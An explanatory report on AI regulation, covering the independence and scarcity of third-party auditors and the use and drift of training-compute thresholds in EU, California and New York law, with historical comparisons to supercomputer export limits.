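Brundage and colleagues address Goodhart's law mainly through audit design. They want auditors to define their own metrics instead of checking only those the company has selected, and to protect the criteria against gaming. Auditors should also be free to change the scope when new problems appear. Without a fixed checklist, a company would find it harder to prepare for the audit, but auditors would have more discretion, so their independence would matter more. Audit findings would also carry conditions and expire when those conditions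 no longer hold, so a company could not keep citing an old result after a major change to its model.

To protect independence, the plan calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and observe waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. It says alternatives to payment by the audited company "should also be urgently explored". This recommendation is weaker than the Gujarat reform, which replaced such payments completely.

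The plan also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator could ban dishonest auditors before the experiment, but auditors had little reason to fear a ban while nobody repeated their measurements. An AI oversight body would therefore need to redo some of the auditors' tests and read the underlying evidence, as well as review their paperwork.

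Several contributors to the plan work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work and influence from it. Their experience makes them a valuable source on what auditors need, but companies and governments should be more cautious about their estimate of how much auditing is necessary.

### Would licensed auditors compete on leniency?

Some supporters of private auditing want to give it a formal role in law. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that government set the outcomes AI systems must achieve and license private organisations to verify that they do. Developers would join voluntarily and receive partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023, and SB 813 followed this general model.

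Private verifiers are attractive because they can hire specialists and develop new tests faster than most government agencies. Several competing verifiers might find better methods than a single regulator would, and a verifier that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set could lose its licence. Freedman also argues that private verification would insulate technical facts from politics. Scholl doubts this, and points out that good evidence for the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics.

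Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would compete to certify developers quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that applied more than the minimum rules would lose clients. In some markets, buyers counter this pressure by wanting strict checks. Someone buying a building, for example, does not want it to burn down. Customers of an AI company may care less about strict audits, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Government licences do not solve this problem, because credit rating agencies had it despite their official certification.

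Losing a licence is a real threat only if failures become visible soon enough. Suppose a lenient verifier has a 1 per cent chance each year of certifying a model that causes a disaster. It would have about a 90 per cent chance of operating for ten years without one. During that time, it could take clients from stricter rivals while the government saw good outcomes.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the easiest verifier, but Scholl thinks it would also eliminate the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, since auditors there could earn more by being accurate even though plants did not choose them. An AI regulator could pay assigned auditors according to how well they find problems.

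To do that, the regulator would need a way to measure auditors' accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could similarly give auditors test models with deliberately hidden flaws, and pay an auditor who found nine of ten more than one who found five. Auditors might then specialise in the kinds of flaws that regulators know how to plant, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new ones. Even then, good results on these tests would be weak evidence that an auditor could find entirely new dangers.

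A central pool is easier to set up. If every large developer paid a levy proportional to its revenue, none could cut its own auditor's income in response to a bad report. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy. Charitable funding also separates the auditor from the company, and it has become substantial. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can change their priorities, so an essential safety check should probably not depend on them.

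### Too few auditors, and doubts about their neutrality

More access does not automatically produce better evidence, an objection Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which records matter.

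In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The three investigators needed more time, more colleagues or better tools to get through the material, rather than more access to files.

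Qualified auditors are hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot assess work that none of them understands. People with this knowledge often work for AI companies, which want to keep them. The shortage also weakens other remedies. If only four audit teams can examine the most advanced models, assigning teams at random changes little, and a regulator will hesitate to ban one, as governments have been reluctant to close large accounting firms.

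Because the field is small, many auditors have personal ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Auditors should disclose such ties in their reports, although neither of these shows that an investigation was biased.

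Critics also complain about evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Friends at an AI company might make an evaluator too lenient, but a strong prior belief that AI is dangerous might make the same evaluator too severe. Having people with different views examine the same evidence and publish their disagreements might guard against both biases, but it would use even more of the few available experts.

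Embedding can also create new ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators may come to see the staff as friends. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this, but the companies fear that they will carry secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect the companies' secrets but leave even fewer people available for each audit.

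## Compute thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Regulators cannot examine every model closely because so few people are qualified to audit advanced AI. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York select models for scrutiny largely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They use it as a proxy for a model's risk of causing large-scale harm.

### Why lawmakers count operations

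Models trained with more compute generally make fewer prediction errors and can do more, including more dangerous things. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that this makes compute the best available first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. More compute also costs more, so a high enough threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models need a closer look, but generally not to decide which safeguards a model finally needs.

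There are two ways to calculate a model's training compute. One multiplies its active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it is trained on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. The other uses the speed of the chips and the length of the training run. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so 10,000 of them at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10^25 in about 13 weeks.

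In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, and an author with the earlier paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is about 6 per cent below a detailed count, but the two methods can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. That difference hardly matters for a model far from the threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to it counts as above or below.

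The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of revenue. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and estimates that such training costs tens of millions of euros.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) applies its heaviest duties only to developers above that threshold whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments brought it close to California's law.

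### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a model that needed *C* operations will need *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations will need about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, far below the EU's threshold.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies that efficiency improved between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

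| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10^25 | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Better estimates are hard to get because experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, as Erben and colleagues point out. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even an accurate average could mislead a regulator about the next year.

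The compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the largest training run uses 10^25 operations today and grows fourfold a year, it will use 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. A new model at 10^25 would then have a sixteenth of the leader's compute, but the law would still treat it as one of the most advanced.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls a rule underinclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers, and overinclusive when it catches cases that its purpose does not cover. A fixed compute threshold can become both at once, missing efficient new models that are as capable as regulated models were two years earlier while catching models that have fallen far behind the leading ones.

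A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should therefore lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise it as those models grow. The EU has mostly chosen the second aim, since the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

### Capability that training compute misses

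In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Suppose training the larger model took 5 × 10^25 operations, and producing the answers and training the smaller model on them took another 2 × 10^24. The smaller model may be nearly as capable as the larger one, but it exceeds the EU's threshold only if the count includes the larger model's training.

A start-up that uses distillation, training its model on answers from another company's model, usually does not know how much compute went into that other model, so it cannot accurately count that compute toward a threshold. California's definition includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to an earlier model, but does not mention distillation. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions.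 They warn that any definition gives developers a reason to prefer methods it leaves out.

Compute at the time of use also matters. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and a user who pays for more of this computation can get better answers without any change in the model's training compute.

Improvements made after the main training run can also take little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually used only about 1 per cent of the main run's compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25, while its official total would rise only to 8.08 × 10^24. Partly because fine-tuning used so little compute, they recommended leaving it out of the count. That argument has weakened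 as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

If companies stopped training larger models and relied on improving old ones with little additional compute, compute thresholds would stop working as early warnings. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025.

A developer can also keep training compute just below the threshold. In the earlier example, training on 17 trillion tokens would have used 1.02 × 10^25 operations, and cutting the text by 12 per cent brings that back to 9 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler consider compute difficult to game because using less of it generally makes a model weaker. Their argument is persuasive for large cuts, but a 12 per cent cut probably weakens the model only slightly.

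To check the compute that companies report, Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both methods of calculation. They admit that this would not detect a company that falsified the inputs to both. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but an honest developer with an efficient method would look just as suspicious.

### Supercomputers and chips

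The US government has had trouble with computing limits before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on proxies, gives the history of this limit.

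| Year | Limit (millions of operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The U.S. export limit on computer speed rose about 436-fold in nine years because foreign manufacturers were selling ever faster computers. An outdated limit cost American companies sales without keeping fast computers from anyone who wanted them.

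In the late 1990s, buyers also became able to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit could not solve this, and a limit low enough to stop clusters would have covered the ordinary computers in them. The government still did not replace the measure until 2006.

AI thresholds are better designed in that they count the operations on every chip used for training, so a developer can't avoid them by linking many slower chips. The closest equivalent workaround is probably to train a chain of models, each partly on the output of others, with no single model's total above the threshold.

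Regulators responded faster with export rules for AI chips. After the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to comply, mainly by slowing the connections between chips. It sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department announced a rule that covered both, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that it took effect within a week.

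Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but a year passed between the two rules. The department could easily learn of Nvidia's redesigned chips because the company sold them openly, whereas a regulator may never hear about a model that stays just below a compute threshold.

### Governance misspecification

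*The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows its central idea from AI safety research, which distinguishes what designers want from a system, what they specify, and how the system behaves. The legal equivalents are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts apply it. A rule is misspecified when its proxies fail and its effects no longer serve its purpose.

A legal definition can cover the wrong things even when nobody is gaming it. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one.

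Compute thresholds are a hard test for the article's advice to use fewer proxies, state a rule's purpose, review the rule periodically and update it quickly.

Some laws work without proxies; US antitrust law, for example, directly bans agreements in restraint of trade. An AI law could ban the release of dangerous models, but developers would not know before training whether a model would be covered, and officials would have wide discretion. The article concedes that the 2023 US executive order, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it, almost certainly needed a proxy of this kind.

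Stating a rule's purpose helps when its wording is unclear, but a numerical threshold leaves little room for interpretation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below a threshold of 10^26, whatever the rule's stated purpose. Even when a definition is written in words, courts may refuse to broaden it to serve the law's purpose. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 charged royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. In a case about an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court recognised that exempting the device would "effectively eviscerate" the law, but did so because the text was plain.

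There is also little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses, according to the article. They may be more useful to the people who revise a rule than to judges. SB 53 directs reviewers to keep its definition focused on models "at the frontier", which means raising the threshold as leading models grow.

The same law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can make the change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust its scope, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. One version of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by having a state body choose the compute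 figure from 2027, according to the California Assembly.

The article reports that US agencies often treat reviews as a formality, though reviews often work well in other countries. The supercomputer limit suggests that frequent revision is not enough. The government revised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, but changing the number did not help once clusters had made the speed of a single machine irrelevant.

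### The EU's unrevised line

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which is faster and easier than passing a new law, but so far it has not used this power to change the threshold.

France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains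 that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, to focus on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, according to the AI Act guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the number of models is near the upper forecast, the AI Office will have very few staff to oversee each one.

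Changing the compute threshold quickly creates problems for developers. A training run typically takes two to six months, so a company could start a run that the law doesn't cover and be subject to the law by the time it finishes. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing likely future thresholds in advance.

Another option is an automatic rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempt every model below it, including its own smaller ones. Companies can also game regular reviews by timing their projects and disclosures around them.

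### The case for a crude rule

Schauer answers such complaints by arguing that a rule may be worth having even if it fits its purpose badly. His example, recounted in the misspecification article, is a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Some people drive safely above 55 and others drive dangerously below it, but "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce consistently than "drive safely".

With a compute threshold, developers can work out whether a model will be covered before they pay to train it, and officials have little room for favouritism. Covering a harmless model imposes only a limited burden if crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and testing.

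The comparison with speed limits is imperfect because the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it did two years ago. A crash at 55 miles per hour is about as dangerous as it was then, but a model trained with 10^25 operations may not be. Speed limits also work alongside laws against dangerous driving at any speed, and a compute threshold needs a similar rule to cover dangerous models below it.

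### Alternatives to compute

Capability tests measure risk more directly than compute thresholds do. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend testing in stages, with the most expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This would save money, but it would also give developers another reason to want low scores on the cheaper tests. The results come only after training, so regulators can't use them to learn in advance that a powerful model is coming.

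Regulators could also count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Reach matters for harms that grow with use, such as bias. A user count would miss a model that a single attacker uses to build a weapon, and nobody can count users before release.

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering every firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Regulators would then not have to decide which operations belong to which model, and a distilled model would be covered along with the one it learned from. But spending and revenue are also proxies for risk, and a laboratory funded by investors could train the world's most capable model with almost no revenue.

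California's combination of tests partly deals with this case. A developer above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue must still publish basic information about its models and report serious safety incidents. But the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met both tests when it was written. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

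Unlike California, the EU can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Companies with models above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about a model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, though such evidence is hard to produce before the model exists.

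Designation could cover an efficient or distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, but the Commission has to know about the model first. Developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, so it would have to find these models itself by following benchmark results, listening to outside researchers and asking developers for the technical documents that the Act requires them to keep.
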